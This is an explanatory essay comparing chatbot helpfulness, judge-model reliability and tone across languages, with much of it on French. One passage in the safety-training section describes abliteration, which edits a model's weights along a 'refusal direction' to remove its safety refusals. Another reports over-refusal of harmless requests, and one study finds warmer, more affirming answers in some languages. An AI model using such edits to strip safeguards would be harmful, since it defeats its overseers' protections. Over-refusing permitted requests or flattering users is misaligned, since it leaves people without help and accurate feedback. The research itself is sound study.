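Whitehouse and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot learns from a judge's scores, which agreement on a fixed set of answers doesn't show. They used their trained Qwen3 4B judge to tune a Qwen3 4B chatbot. Other judges then compared its answers with those of the untuned version, as did native speakers in ten language varieties, including the French of France.

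| Judged by | Tuned version preferred | Untuned version preferred | Tie | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, 10 varieties | 55.7% | 35.2% | 9.1% | 0.36 |
| Trained Llama 4 Scout, same 10 | 69.7% | 9.6% | 20.7% | 0.86 |
| Trained Llama 4 Scout, all 47 | 63.9% | 9.2% | 27.0% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1, all 47 | 77.9% | 11.3% | 10.8% | 1.16 |

*Results from Whitehouse and colleagues. Scores run from 1 to 5.*

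The native speakers confirmed that the chatbot had improved, which is good evidence for model-generated feedback. But in the same ten varieties, the model judge closest to them overstated the improvement by half a point (0.6 in the paper's introduction), giving an estimate more than twice theirs.

The judge was even worse at detecting when answers had deteriorated. People preferred the untuned version in 35.2% of comparisons, while the judge preferred it in 9.6%. Even if people agreed with every one of those choices, the judge caught at most 27% of the answers they thought tuning had made worse.

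Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that model judges reward a "stylistic caricature" of native speech. A model might rate a French reply full of *du coup* and *franchement* as authentic even if a Parisian would find it an imitation. They didn't test this explanation, but it would explain why a judge finds improvement almost everywhere. The same tendency could have inflated the win rates that judges gave to chatbots tuned on English or model-generated feedback.

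### Text that sounds translated

A judge might also reward translationese. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested this in 30 languages, ten each with large, medium and small amounts of available data. The judge compared a human text with a version that a machine had translated into another language and back. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only verdicts that stayed the same:

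bias = consistent verdicts for the machine version / all consistent verdicts

If a judge gave consistent verdicts on 160 pairs and chose the machine version in 24 of them, its bias would be 15%. GPT-4o showed very little bias in languages with plenty of data and much more in those with little. It tended to prefer texts whose internal representation was closer to that of English, and texts that were easier to predict from an English translation.

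This is reassuring for French, which has plenty of data, but the test covers only part of the problem. The human texts came from Belebele, a reading test with the same passages in 122 language varieties, so most were probably translations too. GPT-4o can evidently tell a careful human translation from a machine translation, but it might still miss the English idiom behind *à la fin de la journée*, which a human translator could also overlook.

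Zhang and colleagues reduced the bias by training a judge, DIBJudge, with two internal channels. One learns to predict the verdict, and the other captures how close a text is to English and how predictable it is. A penalty discourages the two from carrying the same information. DIBJudge chose the machine version in 8.3% of consistent verdicts, compared with 24.7% for a judge trained on the same data in the ordinary way. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench, so reducing the bias didn't make the judge worse at ranking.

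### Would another person do any better?

Supporters of judge models can reply that these tests set too high a standard, because people disagree too. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time when rating InstructGPT, and Wu and colleagues cite 63% agreement for English summaries and dialogue. It would be unreasonable to reject a judge model that agrees with a French rater about as often as another French rater would.

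*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this reply. It used GPT-5-mini to measure how much safety training reduces helpfulness in different languages. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese checked the model by comparing about 100 of the same pairs without seeing its verdicts.

| Language | Same verdict, ties included | Kappa | Same winner, if neither called a tie |
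|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.6% | 0.66 | 93.0% |
| Korean | 76.5% | 0.63 | 87.8% |
| Chinese | 77.1% | 0.65 | 89.6% |

*Agreement between GPT-5-mini and one native speaker per language, from the results of Yoon and colleagues.*

Most disagreements were about whether a pair was a tie. The judge and the speaker chose opposite winners in only 20 of 292 comparisons. The judge might do at least as well in French, which has more training text than Korean, but no French speaker took part.

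With about 100 pairs per language, the study could have missed a ten-point difference between English and Korean. It also had only one rater per language, so it can't show how often two Korean speakers would have agreed.

The kind of comparison matters even more. The prompts were requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, and the judge had to decide which answer was more helpful, which depends mainly on whether the chatbot refused and how much usable information it gave. When Yoon and colleagues translated 2,700 pairs of answers from Chinese, Korean and Thai into English and had GPT-5-mini judge them again, the average result changed by less than one percentage point and the two sets of verdicts correlated at 0.78. The judge evidently didn't need the original wording for most of this work. A French version of the study would therefore show little about whether the judge can tell a natural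 sentence from a stiff one, or a welcome *tu* from an impertinent one.

The comparison with human disagreement also leaves out whether the errors cancel out. Raters who err independently can correct one another by majority vote. Asking one model judge three times helps much less, because it will usually make the same mistake again. Several judges will do little better if they all learned from similar English data. Training can then teach a chatbot to repeat the shared mistake in every answer. French raters can share blind spots too, but a developer can correct for that by hiring an editor.

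### What a developer can leave to a judge

A language model judge is useful for comparing two French answers to a French prompt when they differ in substance. It can discard incomplete, incorrect or unnecessarily cautious answers and choose the best of many candidates, as long as the task doesn't require specialist or local knowledge. It can also run after every change to the chatbot and flag a large drop in quality. Its verdicts are more reliable when it is shown both answers together, then again in the opposite order.

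Raw scores from a model judge can't reliably show whether a chatbot is better in French than in Hindi, because a difference of half a point may come from the judge or the language of its instructions. The scores are also a doubtful measure of how much a chatbot has improved if it was trained on a model's preferences. The judge's verdicts on register, local customs and whether the French sounds native are guesses that need to be checked with French speakers.

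Researchers often don't check judge models against reference labels in languages other than English. The 2026 survey examined 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual settings or low-resource languages. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One project built a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers did not check the judge. Ten of the 33 used only GPT models as judges, so a flaw shared by GPT models would affect all ten.

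Checking a language-model judge in French takes far fewer people than replacing it with human raters. If a judge agrees with French speakers about 77% of the time, 100 comparisons are enough to measure that rate to within about eight percentage points, and 1,000 to within about three. At five minutes per comparison, the time Karya's raters took in India, 1,000 comparisons would take one rater about 83 hours. The sample should include answers the chatbot gives after training, since the judge is most likely to be wrong about those. Developers can also check a judge against compar:IA's French votes, including those they aren't allowed to use for training.

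## How much less helpful chatbots are outside English

The best chatbots now answer exam questions almost as well in French as in English. The gap can be larger for practical questions, at least in Spanish, because a useful answer has to include every deadline and exception that applies. Chatbots are further behind in low-resource languages such as Yoruba and Quechua, though how far depends heavily on the model and the test.

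### Exam questions in French and Yoruba

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives results by language for four current Claude models on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions available in 42 languages. Each figure in the table is a percentage of the same model's English score. Fable 5.2 is the most capable of the four and Haiku 5.5 is the smallest.

| Language | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
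|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| French | 97.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Hindi | 96.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Swahili | 94.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 87.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

When a model's English score is high, reporting its scores in other languages as percentages of it makes the increase in mistakes look small. Suppose a model answers 90% of the English questions correctly. If it kept 97.7% of that score in French, as Haiku did, it would get 87.9% right, and its mistakes would rise from 10 to about 12 per 100 questions. If it kept 87.0% in Yoruba, as Haiku did, they would rise to about 22. Anthropic also ran the models at their maximum reasoning effort, which everyday questions would rarely justify.

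The gap for low-resource languages used to be much wider. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o answered 94.8% of a set of school science questions correctly in English, 86.5% in Swahili and 65.8% in Yoruba. Its Yoruba score was about 69% of its English one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, scored 27.3% in Yoruba, close to what guessing among four options would give. The two companies used different tests, so their figures clearly show the direction of progress but not its exact size.

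Averages across languages don't show this kind of variation. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a slightly older model, Anthropic reports an average of 94.0% on Global-MMLU across all 42 languages but gives no separate figure for French or Yoruba. The model also averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages.

All these tests check whether a model picks the right option, which it can do even if it writes French poorly. On its page, Anthropic hints at this difference when it suggests that developers ask Claude for "idiomatic speech as if it were a native speaker" to make its answers more fluent.

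### When exam scores and users disagree

If multilingual exams measured what users care about, models with higher scores should also win more votes. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tested this on three openly available models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B. Each has a version that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't, so there were six models to rank.

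They compared the models' ratings on LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, with their scores on two multilingual tests. MT-AIME24 consists of competition mathematics problems translated from English, and INCLUDE of exam questions from different regions in their original languages. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings and n is the number of models:

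ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. The correlation with users' votes was −0.09 for MT-AIME24 and −0.26 for INCLUDE. By contrast, MT-AIME24 had a correlation of 0.94 with a recent English mathematics competition, and INCLUDE had a correlation of 0.83 with a hard English test of general knowledge. The reasoning versions scored far higher on the mathematics problems, but users often did not prefer them.

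Skorobogat and colleagues read all the errors that the reasoning version of Qwen3 made in 11 languages. On the French mathematics problems, every error came from faulty reasoning rather than from misunderstanding the French. The models also did most of their reasoning in English, whatever language they answered in.

Six models are too few for the two negative correlations to show that higher exam scores make users less satisfied. Skorobogat and colleagues also deliberately chose models of similar strength. In a sample that included weak models, exam scores and votes would probably rise together, because stronger models tend to do better on both.

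The criticism applies less to Anthropic's table than to rankings of different models, because dividing a model's French score by its English score removes much of the effect of reasoning ability. Fable's 99.6% is good evidence that it understands French exam questions, but it doesn't measure how well Fable writes in French.

### Translating there and back

Skorobogat and colleagues propose a test in which a model translates an English passage into another language and back into English, and a judge model compares the result with the original. The judge subtracts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as a complete loss of meaning. A passage needs at least 80 points out of 100 to pass, so a single critical error fails it.

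They ran this test with French and six other widely spoken languages, and the share of passages that passed had a correlation of 0.94 with users' votes. For six models, the formula above simplifies to ρ = 1 − Σd²/35. Swapping two neighbours gives Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.94, so the two rankings differed by one swap. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders match the votes at least this well, so a random order would have a 0.8% chance of doing so. This is an impressive result, but a different choice of six models could easily have produced a lower correlation.

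The full benchmark, *Lost in Translation*, is harder. It takes each of 200 passages through four languages in a row and then back to English. One chain goes through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and then Guarani. No chain includes French, but the closest available comparison is the three chains of well-resourced languages, which include German and Russian.

| Model | Well-resourced chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
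|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 94.7% | 59.2% |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8% | 80.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 89.0% | 81.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 80.0% | 61.0% | 1.2% |

*Share of passages that passed, from the results of Skorobogat and colleagues.*

The chains exaggerate the weakness of any single translation, because one bad step among the five can ruin a passage. If each translation succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, 59% of passages (0.9⁵) would survive, which is Gemini's result for the low-resource chains. Among those chains, Gemini passed 78.5% of passages on the African one, which includes Swahili and Amharic, but 40.0% on the South American one.

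The 22 models did worst on slang and other informal writing, passing an average of 30.8% of informal passages, compared with 61.5% of those that tested basic meaning. Reasoning lowered DeepSeek's pass rate on informal passages from 36.6% to 27.8% but raised GLM-5's from 33.1% to 45.9%. Despite these mixed results, Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that reasoning consistently makes informal translation worse.

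Round-trip translation can also hide faults that a French reader would notice. *Tu* and *vous* both come back as "you", and the clumsy *à la fin de la journée* comes back as "at the end of the day", matching the original English. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that awkward phrasing and the wrong level of formality can disappear on the way back. They tested 60 especially difficult passages, including idioms and shifts of register, and the models ranked in much the same order as before. This supports the ranking, although the judge still saw only English.

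### Election questions in Spanish

In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, asked six chatbots about voting in ten American states. For each state, they asked 15 practical questions and 5 based on false or misleading claims (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They asked every question in both English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

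On the practical questions, 71% of English answers and 55% of Spanish ones were accurate and complete. The difference is 16 percentage points, although one of the report's key findings calls it "16 percent". The Spanish share was more than a fifth lower than the English share.

| Chatbot | Accurate and complete in English | Change in Spanish, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | −7 |
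| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than −20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | −14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | more than −20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | more than −20 |

*Results for practical questions, from de la Fuente and colleagues.*

With 900 answers in each language, chance can't explain the overall gap. But each chatbot gave only 150 answers per language, so GPT-5.5's seven-point drop is within the margin of error. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once and collected most answers through developer interfaces, which may lack the public apps' election safeguards. Several of the companies have since released new models.

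Most of the decline came from omissions. Outdated or false answers rose from 12% to 18%, and incomplete or unclear answers accounted for the other ten points or so of the decline. A typical Spanish answer had the main fact right but left out a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of identification. When asked "Can I vote by mail?", the chatbots gave accurate and complete answers 77% of the time in English and 42% of the time in Spanish. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so shorter answers don't explain the omissions.

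Literal translation caused some of the confusion. Some Spanish answers mixed up polling places with county election offices, which could send a voter to the wrong building.

The chatbots may also have looked things up less often in Spanish. Across both languages, only a third of the practical answers without a cited source were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues found no sources in one Spanish answer in six, compared with about 3% in English, though they report those shares while discussing the questions with false claims. If the shares were the same for practical questions, about 64% of the Spanish answers with sources would have been complete, against roughly 72% in English. That gap is about 8 points, compared with 16 for all practical answers. This doesn't prove that searching would fix the other answers, since chatbots may skip the search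 on questions they would answer badly anyway, but developers could easily test whether it does.

The language gap almost disappeared when a question contained a false claim. The chatbots rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Journalists and fact-checkers have widely covered many of these claims, and rejecting one doesn't require a complete list of rules. The Spanish answers were still less useful in one respect, because they directed people to official sources 69% of the time, compared with 81% in English.

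Grading could itself have introduced a language bias. A language model first looked for errors in each answer, and seven analysts then graded the answers using a reference answer. The analysts later reviewed 300 answers to the questions where English and Spanish grades differed most, comparing the two versions side by side. Inconsistent grading is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

These results may not apply when a French speaker in Lyon asks about French elections, because the chatbot could draw on official pages in French. They are more relevant when someone asks in French about an American visa, because the chatbot then has to find rules published mainly in English and explain them fully in another language, as in ISD's test.

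### What safety training costs in French

Safety training teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make the chatbot less helpful with harmless ones. Yoon and colleagues measured whether this drop in helpfulness differs by language. They compared each of four openly available models with a copy that had lost most of its tendency to refuse.

The method behind these copies, sometimes called abliteration, starts by finding a direction r in the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It then edits the relevant weights W so that they can no longer produce activity in that direction:

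W′ = W − r rᵀW

Here r is a unit vector written as a column, and rᵀ is the same vector written as a row. The edit involves no new training, so most of the model's other abilities should survive.

Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, and GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful answer. Yoon and colleagues define the safety cost as the edited version's win rate. Their main analysis leaves out French, but an appendix gives French results on three sets of 100 questions. The table shows how much higher the safety cost was than in English, averaged over the three sets.

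| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | +10.3 | +10.2 | +14.5 | 0.0 |
| Chinese | −6.0 | +5.6 | +16.1 | +6.2 |
| Korean | +3.8 | +12.2 | +20.1 | −5.6 |
| Ukrainian | +6.0 | +12.7 | +27.2 | −11.3 |

*Safety cost compared with English, in percentage points, calculated from the results of Yoon and colleagues.*

In three of the four models, the cost was at least ten points higher in French than in English. Chance could produce differences of up to about eight points, so these gaps are probably real. French had the highest cost of the eight languages tested on Llama 3.3, even though the model officially supports French. This counts against Yoon and colleagues' suggestion that Llama's relatively low cost in Thai reflects its official support for that language.

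The judge preferred the safety-trained version of Gemma in both English and French, although the edited version won more often in French (32.0% of the time) than in English (17.5%). A higher win rate for the edited version therefore doesn't always mean that safety training made the answers worse. With Llama in French, however, the judge preferred the edited version, which won 60.4% of the time.

Outright refusals explain only part of the difference. On one question set, Gemma refused 12% of French questions and 15% of English ones, yet its safety cost was 33.3% in French and 21.0% in English. When both versions answered, one was usually preferred because it gave more practical steps or covered more of the question. French users who get a vaguer answer may not know that a fuller one was possible.

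The edit could have damaged ordinary abilities more in one language than another. On a general test, it lowered Qwen 2.5's English score by 2.5 points and raised its French score by 0.8, so some of that model's extra loss of helpfulness in French may come from the edited copy being weaker in English. For Gemma, the bias is in the opposite direction, because the edit lowered its French score by 4.2 points and its English score by 2.5.

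Qwen 3 does not fit the pattern. Its cost was the same in French as in English, and 11.3 points lower in Ukrainian. Yoon and colleagues attribute such low costs to safety training that does not take effect outside English, but their figures give mixed support for that explanation. Qwen 3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful requests in English, 7.0% in Arabic and 10.2% in Korean, and the paper does not report the rate for Ukrainian.

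### Separating the causes

The most obvious explanation for the gaps is a shortage of training text. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reports that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses. Many languages spoken in poorer countries have little text online, even some with hundreds of millions of speakers. The order of languages in Anthropic's table fits this explanation, with French near the top and Yoruba at the bottom. But a language with little text usually also has little human feedback and fewer good translators to prepare the test questions, so we can't tell the cause from the order alone.

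Tokenization may make chatbots even less helpful outside English. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model reads it, and developers usually build the tokenizer around the sequences most common in their data. A common English word may be a single token, while an Amharic word may need several. The same question then takes more computation to process and leaves less room for long documents. French should be less affected because it shares an alphabet and many letter sequences with English. None of these studies changed the tokenizer while keeping the rest of the model the same, so they can't show how much tokenization affects helpfulness.

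Missing local knowledge is easier to identify. On INCLUDE, over 96% of the mistakes that Skorobogat and colleagues examined in Bengali and Chinese came from wrong or missing facts, not from misunderstanding the questions. In the ISD test, five of the six chatbots gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters who need to correct a mismatched signature, an error that better Spanish would not have prevented. Giving a chatbot an up-to-date source corrects such mistakes faster than collecting more feedback from native speakers.

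Local knowledge can't explain most of the difference between English and Spanish in that test, because the questions concerned the same rules. De la Fuente and colleagues argue that the chatbots had the knowledge but left parts of it out. The chatbots may have searched less, had more trouble using English sources when writing in Spanish, or learned from English feedback to be thorough mainly in English. The test compares only finished outputs, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

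Yoon and colleagues come closest to isolating one part of post-training, safety training, by comparing two versions of the same model. Their results mostly concern questions that sound dangerous. On ordinary requests, the average extra penalty in five non-English languages, not including French, fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma and from 10.9 points to zero for Qwen 2.5. Safety training is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap in everyday helpfulness.

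They also trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model from the same starting point, both on 60,000 multilingual examples. One copy then received 20,000 more ordinary examples, and the other received 20,000 examples of safe behaviour in English. The loss from safety training was largest in English, at 57.9%, and ranged from 39.5% to 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. This experiment isolates the effect of the safety examples better than editing a finished model does, but it used supervised fine-tuning without preference comparisons and did not test French.

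The clearest evidence on how ordinary preference training affects French comes from an experiment by Yang and colleagues. DPO on English preference pairs raised Llama 3 8B's win rate in French by 9.8 points. Its English win rate rose slightly more, so the gap between the two languages widened from 3.0 to 4.3 points. By GPT-4's judgments, most of the model's disadvantage in French predated preference training.

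## How tone changes with the language, and whether it should

A chatbot can give the same facts in two languages but encourage users in one and criticise their ideas in the other. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, measures such differences in 309,815 real conversations with Claude. Its "values" are qualities of the answers, such as warmth or accuracy, not beliefs that Claude holds.

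In every conversation, the user asked for something with no single right answer, such as advice on whether to take a new job. The sample covered three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most-used languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

### From 339 values to four axes

Anthropic's researchers found 3,307 values in Claude's answers for *Values in the Wild* (2025), and the company later grouped those with similar meanings into 339. Sonnet 4.6 then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

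People writing in different languages may ask for different things, so Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. As a simplified example, suppose 40% of answers about business plans contain encouragement. An answer with encouragement then scores 0.6 above what the topic predicts, and one without it scores 0.4 below. Anthropic used a statistical method to find values for which these differences tend to rise and fall together, and to combine those values into axes.

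| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages at each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences / responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic / English |
| Warmth or rigour | Positive framing, encouragement / accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking / brevity, compliance | English / Arabic |
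| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility / results, optimisation | Dutch / Indonesian |

*The four axes and the languages that Anthropic names at their ends.*

Claude's tone varied most between languages in warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed the user's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Dutch, its candour consisted largely of admitting its own errors.

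### How large the differences are

Anthropic's text gives effect sizes for the three models but describes the differences between languages only in words. On average, Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 leaned 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If conversations follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. A regular user might notice that difference over a few weeks, but probably not from one answer.

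The gaps between languages could be larger or smaller than this. Each language has about 15,000 conversations, so even a gap of 0.03 standard deviations between two languages would probably not be due to chance. A ranking of languages can therefore be statistically reliable even when the differences are too small for anyone to notice.

Anthropic describes no results for French. If French was among the 20 languages, it was not at the end of any axis, since the text names the languages that were. French users may get answers about as rigorous as the English ones, or answers halfway between the English and Arabic ones.

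The four axes also capture only about 15% of the variation left after the controls, according to The Decoder. That is well above the 1.2% (4/339) that any four axes would capture if the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally, so the axes do reflect real patterns. But a language could differ from English in many ways that the axes miss. The 15% also isn't the share that language explains. Most of it could come from differences between conversations in the same language.

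Answers with more warmth tended to have less rigour, but the ends of two other axes could appear together in one conversation: depth with brevity, and candour with execution. An Indonesian answer near the "execution" end may therefore be fully candid.

### Claude as its own labeller

A Claude model labelled the answers of Claude models, and this is more of a concern when comparing languages than when comparing models. Judge models have scored identical content half a point higher in Hindi than in Italian, and a labeller could be similarly biased towards seeing warmth in Hindi.

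Grammar could be one cause of this. Anthropic lists polite language among the signs of warmth in Hindi and Arabic. Hindi, like French, has a polite word for "you" (*aap*), which strangers normally use with each other. If the labeller counts *aap* as polite language, ordinary Hindi answers will get credit for warmth that English answers can't get. The same error would make French answers containing *vous* look warmer, although many French readers would find *vous* more distant than *tu*.

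Anthropic tested for this kind of bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The translated versions should get the same labels, so any systematic difference would come from the labeller or the translation. The company also reviewed labels by hand, but it doesn't rule out some remaining bias. In the earlier study, reviewers confirmed that the extracted values represented the conversations 98.8% of the time, but such a check can miss a slight tendency to label more generously in one language than in another.

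Anthropic is somewhat reassured that the results match the models' reputations. Users had already complained that Opus 4.7 hedges, and Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. The Decoder objects that some of those descriptions came from Anthropic, so they aren't an independent check. They also can't confirm the differences between languages, because Claude has no comparable reputation for being warm in Hindi. Bilingual readers could settle much of this by labelling a few hundred answers in two languages without seeing Sonnet's labels.

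The controls may also be incomplete. People who write to Claude in Hindi may differ in age or profession from those who write in English, and Anthropic acknowledges that signals of these differences could shape the answers. The user's politeness may matter too. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) varied the politeness of prompts in three languages and found that no single level produced the best answers in every language and model. In English, the average quality of a Llama model's answers varied by about 11.5 percentage points with politeness. Two people with the same question may therefore get different answers partly because they asked in the way their language expects.

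### What might cause the differences

Anthropic suggests three causes and hasn't established which of them is at work.

One possible explanation is the amount of training data. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of text. The intended character would then come through fully in English but only partly in Hindi, which is called incomplete cross-lingual transfer. If so, the values Claude expresses in French should be close to those it expresses in English. But Claude also emphasises different values in Chinese and Portuguese than in English, and both languages have plenty of text, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

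If professional documents make up an unusually large share of a language's training data, answers in that language may also reflect the values expressed in them. For instance, a model that had learned French mainly from official letters might be more reserved than one that had learned it from forums.

The remaining possibility is that Claude follows the conversational norms of each language, in which case speakers may want some of the variation. Under the other two explanations, the variation would be accidental, though it could still suit them.

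Measuring the same axes before and after Claude's character training would help separate these causes. If Hindi answers were already much warmer before that training, the difference probably came from the text Claude learned from. If the gap appeared during character training, incomplete transfer would be more likely, and adding Hindi examples to that training should narrow the gap.

### When the advice changes too

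A change in tone is easier to excuse than a change in advice. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, measured the two separately. They asked eight models 600 questions from an online forum about work, friends, family and relationships, in 13 languages, not including French. They analysed the wording of the answers, and also asked each model to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and finding a less direct approach such as mediation.

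The researchers mainly compared two ways of getting a Korean answer, for example. In the first, they asked the question in Korean, and the model answered in Korean. They then translated the answer into English. In the second, they told the model to respond as a native Korean speaker, and it answered in English. One question came from someone whose boyfriend meets every piece of feedback with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5 chose the less direct approach when it answered in Korean, but chose confrontation when it answered in English as a Korean speaker.

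Across languages, the imitation contained more positive and supportive words but less concrete advice and less attention to people's feelings. An answer can therefore sound warmer but be less useful. The imitation differed more from what it imitated in several Romance and Germanic languages than in Japanese, Korean or Chinese, at least in concreteness and attention to feelings. The practical lesson for developers is to test French tone on answers written in French.

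GPT-4o graded many of these qualities using only English translations, which lose some of the original tone. Won and Hu also warn that their results describe how models behave, not how Koreans give advice. Nobody asked Korean speakers which of the two answers they preferred.

*Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (Piper, 2025) found much less variation. Piper paid translators to put 15 questions about values into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and asked three chatbots each question three times in each language. The chatbots gave essentially the same answer in every language to a woman whose husband had hit her, telling her that it was not her fault and where to find help. On borderline questions, they refused more often in English and French than in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese.

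Piper noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in English before answering in the user's language, which may explain some of the uniformity. The sample was small and Piper was looking for large differences in opinion, so smaller shifts in emphasis, like those Anthropic measured, would have been easy to miss.

### French and English at opposite ends on immigration

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, looked for smaller shifts in political writing. Their study covers 11 models, 16 languages including French, and 14 topics. Each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral on every topic in every language, about 74,000 in all.

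The researchers converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the model's own "for" passages from its "against" passages in that language, and applied it to the neutral ones. If p is the probability that a neutral passage belongs with the "for" side, its score is

score = 2p − 1

A passage with a probability of 70% scores 0.4, and a perfectly balanced one scores 0. The method needs no outside definition of the political centre because the model writes both sides.

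Most of the variation (88%) was between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language, largely because the prompts differed in wording. Of the other 12%, language accounted for 62%, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Language thus explained about five times as much variation as the choice of model, but only around 7% of the total. No language leaned the same way on every topic.

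Amayuelas and colleagues standardised the scores and subtracted each topic's average. On immigration, French scored highest of the 16 languages (+0.47) and English lowest (−0.45). Supposedly neutral passages were therefore closer to the case in favour when the prompt was in French, and closer to the case against when it was in English. On democracy, English scored higher than French (+0.52 and −0.25). On gender policies, the two languages were close together, at +0.33 for French and +0.23 for English.

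These scores don't prove that the French passages were more favourable to immigration in absolute terms. If models write a harsher case against immigration in French, an identical neutral passage will seem closer to the case in favour. The prompts also used only one translation of each phrase, made by Claude Opus 4.7. Changing the language moved the score by 0.28 on average, but swapping a word such as "about" for a near-synonym also moved it by 0.16, so a different French translation might have given somewhat different results.

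The human check was small and included no French. Three raters read 98 passages per form in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. Their ratings of individual passages correlated with the classifier's scores at 0.31 to 0.37, while the two English raters' ratings correlated with each other at 0.64. Averages by topic correlated more strongly with the classifier's, at 0.51 to 0.77. This is enough to take the overall pattern seriously, but French readers need to confirm the French figures.

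If these shifts followed the opinions of each language's speakers, a developer could defend them as adaptation. Amayuelas and colleagues found no match between the shifts and World Values Survey responses on any of 11 topics, although 16 languages are too few to rule one out. MIT Sloan (2025) reports that answers do shift with the language along two dimensions from cultural psychology, one of which is whether people see themselves as independent or as part of a group. The two results are compatible, since a model could learn a group-minded style from Chinese text without reproducing Chinese opinion on public transport.

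### The same business plan in Hindi and in Russian

In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each ask Claude to assess the same business plan, and they end up with different ideas of how good it is. Suppose the plan is for a bakery that needs 400 customers a day, and similar bakeries nearby get 150.

The argument for equal candour is that the language of the question has no bearing on the bakery's risk, so it shouldn't affect the warning. The forecast is equally unrealistic in Russian and Hindi, and both owners could lose their savings. Each will use the assessment to decide whether to go ahead, and neither will see the other's answer. If Claude presses only the Russian speaker about the forecast, the Hindi speaker takes a risk without knowing it.

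Anthropic's principles support this view. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks all its current models to be honest, and generally puts honesty ahead of helpfulness. Piper adds that if chatbots give people the same account of the world in every language, people can at least argue from shared facts. Piper also rejects cultural relativism, and doesn't want a chatbot to tell some users that a daughter's education matters less than a son's.

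The argument for local tone is that the force of a criticism depends on what listeners are used to. "You may wish to look at the forecast again" is a serious warning to someone who expects indirect criticism, and an optional suggestion to someone who expects bluntness. Equal treatment should mean that both listeners understand the same thing, so the wording may have to differ. Forms of address are the simplest case, since no one thinks a chatbot is less honest for saying *vous*.

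*One Model, Many Personalities* (2026), an essay by a product manager who builds multilingual AI products, takes this side with a reservation. It argues that imposing the rigour of English answers on every language would also be a bias, but that some of the current variation is almost certainly an accident of the training data. It recommends that people who live in each market decide which differences are accidental. Anthropic likewise accepts that it would have to weigh the views of each language's speakers, and its constitution doesn't yet cover how Claude's values should vary between languages.

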